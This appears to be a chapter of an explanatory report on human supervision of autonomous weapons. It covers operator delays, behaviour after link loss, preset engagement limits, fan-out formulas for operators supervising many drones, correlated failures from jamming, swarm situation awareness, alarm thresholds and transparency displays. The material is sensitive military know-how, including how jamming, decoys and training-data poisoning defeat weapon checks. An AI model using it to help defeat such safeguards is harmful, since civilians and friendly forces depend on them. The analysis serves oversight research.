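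### Operators at a distance

Remote control delays both the picture the operator sees and the vehicle's response to commands. Engineers who work on remotely driven cars often measure how long the camera's picture takes to reach the screen. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) points out that this omits the time between the operator's command and the vehicle's response. It also cites experiments in which longer total delays reduced operators' performance and situational awareness. Delay therefore adds to the estimated intervention time in two ways, because messages take longer to arrive and the operator needs longer to understand the situation.

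A variable delay is worse than a steady one. An operator who knows the picture is always two seconds old can allow for it, but if its age varies between a fraction of a second and five seconds, the operator cannot tell where a moving target is now. The same paper reports that variable delay on mobile networks is a key obstacle to driving cars remotely. Military links differ from mobile networks, but an enemy may be trying to disrupt them.

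Remote operators of cars have the large advantage of time to study the scene. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out a procedure in which a car that meets a problem notifies the operator while it moves into a state of minimal risk. The car has probably stopped by the time the operator takes over, so the operator has no deadline.

Some weapons could enter a state of minimal risk when an operator has too little time to intervene. A ground robot can halt, and a drone can circle until its fuel or battery runs low. A missile in flight cannot pause. A ship's air-defence gun can stop firing, but the attack on the ship continues, so the gun has no state of minimal risk.

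### When the link fails

If the link fails completely, no command can reach the weapon, so it follows a default that someone chose before launch. It may return, circle, land, destroy itself or carry on with the attack.

Some weapons are designed to continue without their operator. Wood and colleagues describe a module from the Ukrainian company TAF Drones that lets a drone keep targeting after electronic warfare has cut off its operator. Such modules are needed because a drone that gives up whenever it loses contact is useless against an enemy with good jammers. But if the drone continues, jamming still helps the enemy, because it cuts off the only person who could have corrected the drone.

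What a drone does after losing contact should depend on what the operator had already decided. A drone two seconds from a tank that the operator selected needs little further judgement, while one with an hour of fuel and an instruction to look for tanks may need a great deal. A sensible compromise is to let the drone finish an attack on a target the operator has already chosen, but forbid it to pick another. The drawback is that the drone wastes its flight if that target has gone.

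This compromise still relies on the drone to recognise the right tank at the end. Wood and colleagues see reliability as the main concern with such weapons. One of their examples is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software can capture fixed targets without its operator in an emergency. Its developers trained the software on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and question whether that is enough. But varied still images contain far more information than consecutive frames of film, so the comparison is not very informative. A better measure would be how often the missile picks the wrong object in realistic conditions.

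A drone in a swarm may also lose contact with the other drones, or with the one that leads them, while the operator is still in contact with the rest. Designers therefore need a default behavior for that case, especially for the drones that carry weapons.

### Limits set before activation

If the crew will often be too late to intervene, designers and commanders should limit what the weapon can do on its own. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, judges the danger by how much damage a weapon could do between the start of a failure and its correction. That damage depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how long the correction takes. In the extreme case, the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

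Suppose a faulty weapon engages a new target every 10 seconds and its crew needs 40 seconds to stop it. The weapon can make four wrong engagements in that time. A preset limit of two engagements halves the damage, even if nobody notices the fault. Most such measures also limit the harm no matter how slowly people react, though all of them have drawbacks.

| Measure | Benefit when the operator is late | Cost |
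|---|---|---|
| Limit on area | The weapon cannot attack anything outside the boundary | Targets escape by crossing it |
| Limit on duration | The weapon stops before its information is badly out of date | The target may appear too late |
| Limit on target type | Fewer friendly or civilian objects fit the profile | The weapon ignores threats that do not fit |
| Limit on number of engagements | The weapon can make only so many errors | The defence may stop during a large attack |
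| Hold fire by default | The weapon does not fire if the operator does nothing | A distracted operator or broken link disables the defence |
| Self-deactivation | A lost or failing weapon becomes harmless | The weapon may switch off when someone needs it |

Limits on a weapon's search area and duration complement each other, because the situation changes more the longer the weapon searches and the farther it goes. Scharre argues that commanders could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some places without civilians, such as under the sea, if they restricted the weapons enough in time and space.

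A duration limit should start from the last time someone checked the situation. In the earlier example of a swarm sent after a tank formation, the reconnaissance was twenty minutes old when the drones arrived. A tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour covers 10 kilometres in that time. A ten-minute limit that began at launch might have let the whole attack go ahead on outdated reconnaissance.

A limit on target type can stop an automatic weapon from firing on friendly aircraft, but it can also make the weapon ignore real threats. The jet that the *Gettysburg* shot down was approaching its carrier at 300 knots, or about 154 metres per second. An automatic weapon with a minimum target speed of 200 metres per second would have ignored the jet, but it would also have ignored the slow attack drones that the Houthis had been using against the same ships.

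Limiting the number of engagements per weapon may not be enough when a force has many copies of one weapon, because Scharre warns that the same fault may affect all of them at once. Twenty weapons with a limit of two engagements each could still make 40 errors, so the force also needs a shared limit, or a rule that a suspected error in one weapon stops the others. A shared stop is riskier for the defenders, because one false alarm could stop every weapon. Operators also take longer to respond when they supervise several weapons.

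### Holding fire and switching off

If a weapon holds fire by default, the operator must approve each shot instead of vetoing the wrong ones. When the operator runs out of time, this default is the safest for friendly aircraft and civilians but the most dangerous for whatever the weapon is defending. Patriot units faced this trade-off after the 2003 shootdowns, when they needed Air Force permission to fire.

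The danger is greatest in a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more missiles at once than the defence can easily handle. Suppose twelve missiles approach, and an operator has 60 seconds to approve shots and needs 10 seconds for each. The operator can approve only six, so the weapon never fires at the other six. If the weapon instead fired unless the operator vetoed the shot, the operator could still check only six, but the weapon would also engage the other six without a human check.

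Hawley acknowledges the second risk in this situation, and his view deserves some weight because he is a critic of automatic mode. He argues that operators who approve every shot, or who supervise too closely to let the automation work, could be overwhelmed. Close supervision can therefore fail even when every operator is alert and competent.

Setting different defaults for different targets, such as automatic fire against ballistic missiles and a hold on anything that might be an aircraft, gives no protection when the weapon gets the target type wrong. Patriot made this kind of error in both shootdowns of 2003, when it reported a missile that was not there.

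Self-deactivation has a similar weakness, because it works only for limits the weapon can measure, such as a time or a boundary. Even then, false navigation signals could make a drone record a position inside its permitted area after it has left.

An enemy who discovers what triggers the shutdown can cause it deliberately. If a ship's gun deactivates whenever its sensors give conflicting readings, an attacker has a reason to create a conflict just before firing. Designers could require a human to confirm the shutdown, but self-deactivation was meant for cases where a human has too little time to act.

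Diplomats disagree about whether a human must keep control throughout an attack, but such control would not prevent the first error when the crew has too little time to intervene. Commanders can sometimes give the crew more time. A radar placed farther forward gives earlier warning, and a second layer of defence lets the crew wait longer before firing. Commanders can also keep friendly aircraft out of the space where a weapon fires automatically, so that an error there is less likely to kill anyone. Pilots must then take longer routes home, and the rule may not work for a damaged jet that can't make the detour.

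## Supervising several weapons at once

Armed forces want one operator to supervise many weapons, but each added weapon leaves less time for the others. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) noted that the American Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two, and that the military was trying to have one operator control several drones instead.

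### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can effectively supervise fan-out. It depends on how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level (neglect time, NT) and how long the operator then needs to restore it (interaction time, IT). Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave an early version of the formula:

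*fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1*

Suppose a drone can search for 120 seconds before it needs a new instruction, which takes the operator 20 seconds to work out and send. While that drone searches, the operator has time to instruct six others. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 120/20 + 1 = 7.

An operator with seven drones would be busy for the entire 140-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator can work for at most 98 seconds per cycle, enough for four drones but not quite five.

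Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing takes longer in a bigger fleet, and recalling takes longer when the robots are in more varied situations. If each extra drone added two seconds to every interaction, the operator in the example could supervise five drones instead of seven. The recalling step is a small version of rebuilding SA that the operator has to repeat at every switch.

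Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run alone, then found that people left them alone for less time than that. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to solve a problem.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common formulas for fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage at once, both gave numbers that were too high. The further the operator's estimate is from the robot's real ability, the further the achieved fan-out falls below the theoretical maximum. An operator who underestimates how long a drone can work alone wastes time checking it, while one who overestimates by a minute leaves it in trouble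 for a minute. With weapons, overestimating is the more dangerous error, and complacency encourages it.

An operator may not be able to tell when an autonomous weapon's neglect time is over. A simple search robot visibly stops when it meets an obstacle, but a weapon that has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier may show no sign of the error.

### Adding the time that machines wait

Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula to include waiting time (WT):

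*fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

A machine may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost SA and does not realise that it needs help. If each drone in the example waits an average of 20 seconds, fan-out falls from 7 to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

The formula gives both kinds of waiting the same weight, which is debatable. The operator's time is wasted when nobody notices a drone's problem, but while a drone waits in a queue, the operator is helping another drone, which the formula already counts as interaction time. The result may therefore be too pessimistic where queues cause most of the waiting.

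In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Nine were serving officers or in officer training, but none had operated drones in service. Each person used one of four planning aids, with three people per aid, in sessions that required either 7 or 13 changes of plan. The most automated aid armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

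Loss of situation awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the measured waits cut the estimated fan-out in the harder sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. The smallest cut was with the veto-only aid, which removed much of the operators' work, but fan-out still fell because they failed to notice problems.

Operators struggled most with an aid that highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. They became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. An aid that supports one part of the job can evidently draw operators' attention away from the rest.

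The percentages are rough because only three people used each aid. Cummings and Mitchell also assumed that operators had lost situation awareness (SA) whenever a drone had a problem and they were doing nothing, so they could not distinguish an operator who had missed the problem from one who was thinking. The experiment is decent evidence that unnoticed problems can limit capacity more than queues do, but it does not justify lowering a real crew's estimated capacity by 36%.

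### The missile experiment

Cummings and Guerlain tested larger numbers of weapons with 42 US Navy personnel, in a simulation of future Tomahawk cruise missiles that operators could redirect in flight. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with about 14 people in each group. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators reassigned them to urgent targets while also handling secondary tasks.

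With 16 missiles, the operators' situation awareness and their results on three separate performance measures were significantly worse. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, report the same pattern whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. They also mention a similar decline among air traffic controllers with more than 16 aircraft.

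The limit in this task was therefore between 12 and 16 missiles. The experiment measured how well people reassigned missiles, but not whether they noticed one heading for the wrong target. An operator might reassign 12 missiles well and still miss such an error. The missiles were also not autonomous weapons, because people chose the targets.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared this result with other studies, nearly all of them simulations of drones or missiles.

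| Machines | What the operator still had to do | Highest number supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with little automation | Navigate and manage the mission | 1 |
| Drones with an autopilot or automatic alerts | Part of the above | 2 |
| Drones that propose plans or actions | Mainly approve or choose between them | 4–5 |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Set overall goals | 8 |
| Redirectable cruise missiles | Reassign targets | 12 |

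The figure for search munitions, which are the closest to an autonomous weapon, depended on abilities that these munitions did not yet have, including dividing tasks among themselves. In most of the studies, experts judged whether performance was acceptable, so the figures do not share a common standard.

One operator can supervise more weapons when doing less of the work, but may not catch as many errors. In one study, operators of simulated combat drones had become used to accepting the computer's proposals, which were usually correct. At higher levels of automation, the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets. These operators had to approve each plan, so requiring approval did not guarantee a proper check. After testing up to eight drones per operator, the designers set the limit at four.

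### When many weapons fail together

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) calculate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage, for robots that do not affect each other's performance. If the robots' problems also arise at different times, the operator can deal with them in turn. But an enemy with one jammer or a convincing decoy can push every weapon in an area past its design limits at once.

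Suppose a jammer hits all seven drones from the earlier example. The operator still needs 20 seconds for each, so the last drone waits two minutes for attention. If each jammed drone will attack the wrong target after 70 seconds, the operator can correct only three in time. Even an operator with four drones, the number the revised formula allowed, would be too late for one.

Such an attack barely changes the averages. If it happens once in ten hours, during which each drone needs help about 257 times, it adds about a quarter of a second to the average wait, which lowers the fan-out given by the revised formula from 7 to 6.9.

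Reliability figures for individual weapons can mislead in the same way, because they don't show how often several weapons are in trouble at once. If each of seven drones is in serious trouble 1% of the time, and the causes are unrelated, two or more are in trouble together about 0.2% of the time. If the same 1% comes entirely from a jammer that affects every drone, all seven are in trouble together 1% of the time.

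Problems can arrive close together even when no enemy is causing them. In the harder sessions of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, when operators had the aid that recommended schedules, most of the queueing came from a few long queues late in the session, when operators had to make several difficult changes of plan.

Simultaneous engagements are harder to supervise when the veto period is short. Operators of Patriot in automatic mode had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, according to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues. If two engagements began together and each took 10 seconds to check, the operator would finish the second check 5 seconds after the weapon had fired.

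One command to the whole group can avoid the queue, if the weapons can still receive it. But the operator must first recognise that seven alerts have one cause, which is hard when each looks like a separate fault. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, hundreds of alarms overwhelmed the operators, who concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the evidence against them. A weapon operator facing a burst of alerts would have less time to find the common cause.

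A decoy may not set off any alerts. If seven drones with the same software all label it a tank, the same features of the decoy probably misled all seven, so their agreement is little better evidence than a single label. The operator may still take the agreement as confirmation.

Planners should therefore base the number of weapons per operator on the worst plausible cluster of failures. In the example, an operator who must correct jammed drones one at a time could supervise only three. A larger number is defensible if a group command works under jamming and the force can accept stopping every weapon at once.

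### What an operator loses sight of in a swarm

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate among themselves, each following fairly simple rules. The operator usually directs the group as a whole rather than each machine. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes one such system from OFFSET, a swarm programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. The operator marks on a touchscreen where ground robots should concentrate, and software sends this pattern to every robot. The operator then monitors the robots' positions and progress plots, and adjusts the pattern.

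Fan-out in its original form does not fit this arrangement, because one instruction can direct ten robots or a hundred. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) reports that a related method worked in simulation and with real robots. It also hypothesizes that operators would not need the mental capacity to manage each robot constantly, which the researchers planned to test by giving people another task at the same time.

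*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) develops a fan-out model that covers group control and tests it in three experiments. Operators needed group control to perform well with large numbers of machines, but they became less able to observe and direct individual ones. That loss may be acceptable with a team of search robots, but it is more troubling with armed drones, because a single drone can kill the wrong people.

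An operator supervising 50 armed drones as they search a valley might see them as a shaded area on a map with a running count of targets found. All three levels of situation awareness (SA) suffer. At level 1, perception, the operator may not notice that one drone is navigating from a false position and drifting over a village, because the shaded area barely changes. At level 2, comprehension, the operator may see the drones gather in the north without knowing whether they have found tanks or are reacting to one another's mistake. At level 3, projection, the operator cannot foresee which drone will attack or how good its view of the target will be, because the drones divide the work among themselves.

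This also limits how the operator can intervene. To abort one attack, the operator must know which drone is making it and be able to command that drone alone. Otherwise, the only option is to stop all 50.

The operator gains some awareness in return, since a gap in the search is easier to see on a map than in 50 camera feeds. Showing every drone separately would not restore full situational awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), which proposes a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, describes how existing interfaces scatter information across camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which makes it hard for operators to form a coherent picture.

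*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of human-swarm teaming in disasters, stresses that software filters, combines and ranks data before the operator sees it. Longo's argument is conceptual and does not measure how much operators miss, but it applies readily to the valley. If the software discards one drone's doubtful reading when it combines the data, the operator sees a count of tanks with no sign of uncertainty and has no reason to question it.

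In practice, a swarm may need several people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team organised itself over five large field experiments. The team settled on five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander planned the mission and followed it on screen but did not direct the swarm. This was one team's practice, not a comparison of crew sizes, but it suggests that "one operator per swarm" can leave out much of the crew. Dividing the work also brings back the problem of team SA, since the engineer may notice a shared fault before the person who can stop the drones does.

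## How a weapon can warn its operator and show its state

An operator with several weapons, or with one very fast weapon, cannot check every engagement. Designers would therefore like the weapon to flag engagements it is likely to get wrong and to show enough of its state for the operator to judge the rest. Puscas describes proposals for systems that send the operator messages such as "I need input" or "I do not know", though these messages are only as reliable as the system's assessment of its own competence.

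### How software assesses its own competence

Software that labels a track or an image usually attaches a confidence score to each label. The score is calibrated if it matches how often labels with that score are right, so that about 90 of every 100 tracks labelled "missile" with 90% confidence are missiles. Engineers check calibration by running the software on test data with known answers.

Calibration can fail when conditions differ from the test. If half the test tracks were missiles, a score of 90% means that a missile is nine times as likely as something else to produce the evidence. On a patrol where only one track in 20 is a missile, the screen still shows 90% for the same evidence, but the probability that the track is a missile is only 32%.

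Software can also give high confidence scores to meaningless input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, cites work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on neural networks that made "high confidence predictions" about unrecognisable images.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such cases by looking for inputs that differ markedly from the training data. One method uses the network to turn each input into a list of numbers, then measures how far that list is from those of the nearest training examples. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software flags the input as unfamiliar. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the AUROC, a common score for these detectors. It is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better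 than chance and 1 is perfect.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful warning, because a weapon may handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested a detector of unfamiliar inputs with classifiers that recognize targets in radar images. The detector correctly flagged every image of pure noise and every picture from an unrelated collection of objects. But it also flagged most of one set of radar images that the classifiers labelled accurately, and fewer images in another set that they labelled less accurately. On images taken from a steeper angle, the classifier for which the detector flagged the most images was also the most accurate. The paper concludes that the detector was "not a good proxy" for finding data the classifiers could not handle.

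That result covers only one detection method, and another might do better. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* cites at least seven, which suggests that none is clearly the best. A crew relying on the detector in the radar experiment would have received many alarms about images the software classified correctly, and no alarm about some that it misclassified.

Checking conditions against the weapon's declared design limits is simpler, needs no machine learning and is easy for a crew to understand. However, makers usually declare limits one at a time, so rain, sea clutter and a low-flying target may all be within limits at once even though nobody has tested the weapon against that combination.

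| Check | A confident error it can miss | A deception it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | A friendly jet with a dead transponder flies just like a missile | A false track copies a missile's speed and course |
| Comparison with training data | The same jet looks familiar, because the data contained many similar missile tracks | A decoy closely resembles the tanks in the data |
| Declared design limits | Every measurement is in range, but the combination is new | False navigation signals place a drone inside its permitted area |

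Deception is harder to detect, because a good decoy is designed to look familiar. An enemy might also corrupt the data that an AI system learns from. The National Academies mention this attack, called data poisoning, and warn that the resulting biases could be difficult to detect. If the enemy had planted examples of a decoy in the training data, the detector would treat that decoy as familiar.

A weapon is more likely to catch deception if it compares sensors that fail in different ways. A false radar track gives off no heat, so an infrared camera pointed at it should find nothing, and that disagreement is a good reason to alert the operator. This works only within the camera's range and in reasonable weather, and a more elaborate decoy might carry a heat source.

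### When nearly every alarm is false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the failures it looks for are rare. Assume that one engagement in 1,000 is beyond the weapon's competence, and that the alarm catches 95% of these and sounds wrongly in 5% of the rest. In 100,000 engagements, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the weapon's competence | 95 | 5 | 100 |
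| Within its competence | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are true. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of a real problem from 0.1% to 1.9%, while silence lowers it to about one in 19,000. But an operator who investigates every alarm will find about 53 false ones for each true one.

The AUROC does not show this, because it stays the same however rare the failures are. For rare cases, *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends a measure based on precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 1.9%, and recall is the share of failures that set off the alarm, here 95%. A buyer who checks only how well the detector separates good engagements from bad ones could think highly of a system whose alarms crews soon learn to ignore.

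Crews would have an understandable reason to ignore the alarm, since there is a 39% chance that 50 consecutive alarms will all be false. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. Operators who have rarely known the alarm to miss anything may therefore ignore it when it sounds and still not look for trouble when it is silent.

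A less sensitive alarm can therefore protect more people. If operators act on only one in ten of the alarms in the example, they respond to about 10 of the 100 real failures. Suppose a higher threshold catches only 70% of failures but gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other engagements. About 41% of its alarms would then be real, and if operators acted on nine in ten of them, they would respond to 63 failures. These response rates are guesses, and a force would have to measure how its own crews respond before choosing a threshold.

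*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that people are more likely to rely on automation if it is right more than 70% of the time. The original alarm meets that threshold because it is right in 95% of engagements, counting those in which it correctly stays silent. Planners who want to predict whether crews will respond should instead look at precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

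Precision also changes with the situation. If heavy jamming pushes one engagement in 20 past the weapon's competence, and the alarm's error rates stay the same, half of all alarms are true. A crew that learned to dismiss the alarm during quiet patrols may still dismiss it during jamming.

### Where the threshold should sit

The right threshold depends on what the alarm does. Let *p* be the probability that an engagement is beyond the weapon's competence, given the detector's measurements. Let *C* be the loss that a false alarm causes and *L* the loss that a true alarm prevents on average, allowing for operators who respond too late or wrongly. The alarm is worth sounding if *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, so the threshold for *p* is *C*/(*C* + *L*).

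If the alarm only prompts the operator to look at a track, a false alarm wastes a little attention. If that does 1/200 as much harm as a true alarm prevents, the alarm should sound whenever *p* is above about 0.5%. If the alarm stops a ship's gun during an attack, a false alarm could get people killed. When a false alarm does half as much harm as a true one prevents, the alarm should sound only if *p* is above 33%.

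One detector can therefore have two thresholds, a low one that puts a quiet marker beside the track and a high one that interrupts the engagement. When the operator is busy, checking one track means neglecting another, so even the marker may need a higher threshold during a large attack.

Research on graded warnings is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which a three-step alarm, with a middle setting such as "potentially too high", produced better results than a two-state alarm. They also cite two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, who asked people to judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image with the help of an automated aid. People did not use the aid any better when it displayed its certainty, whether as a percentage, a ratio or another rating.

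Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms. If both have the error rates in the original example and their errors are unrelated, 27% of joint alarms are true, and the pair still catches 90% of failures. But two programs that analyse the same radar data will probably share some errors, so adding a separate sensor is more useful than adding a second program.

### What the display should show

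An alarm gives the operator a reason to look at the display, which must help them decide what to do. Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what such a display should contain, called situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT). The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the machine. In the earlier example of a frigate in automatic mode, with an unidentified track 150 seconds from its firing line, a display based on SAT might read as follows.

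| SAT level | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and intends to do | Automatic mode. Will fire at this track in 150 seconds. |
| 2 | Why | Rated hostile: no IFF reply, heading for the ship. Flight schedules not checked. |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | Expects to hit. Identity doubtful: IFF receiver failed twice this hour. |

The crew of the *Gettysburg*, which did not know that its identification equipment was failing, would have most needed the final entry.

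Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. This saves reading time, but it removes the entry that would show that the weapon labeled a target "hostile" because it received no reply. When a weapon might be wrong about its target, a very short reason is probably worth the extra second to read.

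Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case, because an operator who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less. The aim is for the operator to accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, so an experiment has to measure both.

### Mercado's experiment and its successors

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the SAT model. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Plan A was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

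Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The simplest display showed only the plan. Another added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and capabilities, in a text box and in a graphic with wedges of different sizes. The fullest display also showed uncertainty by making wedges or vehicle icons transparent and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

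*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, reports that participants correctly followed the agent 87% of the time when they saw its reasons, about 11 percentage points more than when they saw only its plan. The rate was 89% when they also saw the uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues found that as transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, without a higher workload or slower responses.

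The agent's errors resembled an important kind of weapon error because the facts it lacked came from outside the machine. But people have far more reason to check an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight than a weapon that rarely fails. The 87% and 89% are also rates of accepting good advice. A weapon crew most needs to reject bad advice, and later research suggests that this is harder to improve.

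Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students a similar task of 200 missions each, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. The fuller display showed how the system had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. With this display, participants accepted correct advice more often (about 91% of the time, compared with 86% without it) and decided a second faster. They rejected wrong advice 73% of the time with it and 72% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

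The fuller display made many of the system's errors visible. For example, if the system had overlooked rain that would slow a vehicle, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Participants could have found the omission by comparing the graph with the map, but the extra information made them more inclined to agree with the system. They were still better overall at telling right advice from wrong, mainly because they rejected good advice less often.

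About half the participants also saw a confidence label. The system was right in 90% of the missions marked "highly" confident and 60% of those marked "somewhat" confident, and the participants knew this. They used the labels, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They rejected 74% of wrong advice when the system was somewhat confident and only 64% when it was highly confident. A well-calibrated score can therefore make the rare confident error more dangerous, because it gives people a good reason not to check the advice.

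Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence in each case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct. A weapon crew that did the same would hold fire against some real missiles.

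*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a similar imbalance. More transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 94% but did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice. Among people with the fuller display, those using the more reliable system rejected less of its wrong advice than those using the less reliable one, apparently because complacency made them read the explanations less closely.

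The wider evidence is more favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. It found that transparency had promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. It did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored the machine. An operator with a veto counts as a supervisor but spends most of a quiet watch monitoring, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

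### When more information makes things worse

Extra information takes time to read and can confuse the operator. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Their situation awareness improved when the display showed the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty. In another experiment, by Wright and colleagues, participants guiding a convoy received advice such as changing route because of dense fog. Adding the time of the fog report seemed to create ambiguity, and Bhaskara lists this among the studies where extra information made performance worse.

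The second result is awkward for weapons, because the age of a report can be essential. In the earlier example of drones sent after a tank formation, the problem was that the reconnaissance was twenty minutes old. If a display shows only a time, the operator has to work out what it implies. The display could instead show how far the tanks might have travelled since the report, for example as a widening circle on the map.

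Operators' preferences are a poor guide to what they need. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable but improved performance. A designer who relied on users' ratings might have removed the uncertainty display even though it was helping.

Puscas discusses a display that shows a weapon's operator an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. She asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% means, and whether the screen should show "87% certainty" or "13% uncertainty". Knowing the number isn't enough to answer any of these questions.

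The thresholds calculated earlier for a ship with 30 sailors at risk show why. When the probability of a missile is 87%, the operator should let the weapon fire if the alternative is a friendly jet (threshold 6%), but stop it if the alternative is a full airliner (threshold 91%). The display should therefore show the most likely alternative along with the probability of a missile, as in "missile 87%, airliner 12%" instead of just "missile 87%".

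Explanations can raise trust in a wrong output. Puscas warns that they can persuade operators who should check further, reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, or mean different things to different people. One popular technique, LIME, makes small changes to an input and records how the output changes. For a track labelled "missile", it might show that the label depends mainly on speed. That would correctly describe the software's calculation, but a friendly jet can fly at the same speed, so the label could still be wrong. An operator could easily mistake a clear explanation for evidence that the label is correct.

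Puscas notes that LIME is also unreliable at times, and most current explanation methods make sense mainly to machine-learning experts. Even a good explanation may arrive too late to use in combat. Explanations are probably more useful after an engagement, when the crew has time to study an error and correct its understanding of the weapon.

Operators can receive some information before their watch begins. In a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants in advance which factors an imperfect aid used to make its recommendations. They followed the aid more and performed better. For a weapon crew, such a briefing could cover the factors the weapon leaves out, such as flight schedules, and leave the screen free to show what has changed. But the briefing may go out of date if the weapon's software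 keeps learning or is updated.

Cutting information from a display can also hide something the operator needs. Puscas cites studies of reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera" and had little interest in flying the aircraft. Designers responded by removing direct control of roll, pitch and yaw from the interface, and the operators lost nothing they needed for the mission. On an air-defence display, though, a clean symbol for a hostile aircraft may conceal conflicting readings from two sensors. Many specialists Puscas quotes think this kind of simplicity only hides a system's complexity from its users. A better design keeps the symbol simple but marks the conflict and lets the operator open the raw readings in one step.

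Puscas also objects that if a weapon displayed its reasoning completely, others might hold the operator solely responsible for any error because all the information was on the screen. This would be unfair to an operator who had ten seconds to read it. Investigators should ask what a trained person could have understood in that time, and designers can find out by testing the display at the speed of a real engagement.

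### Adaptive autonomy

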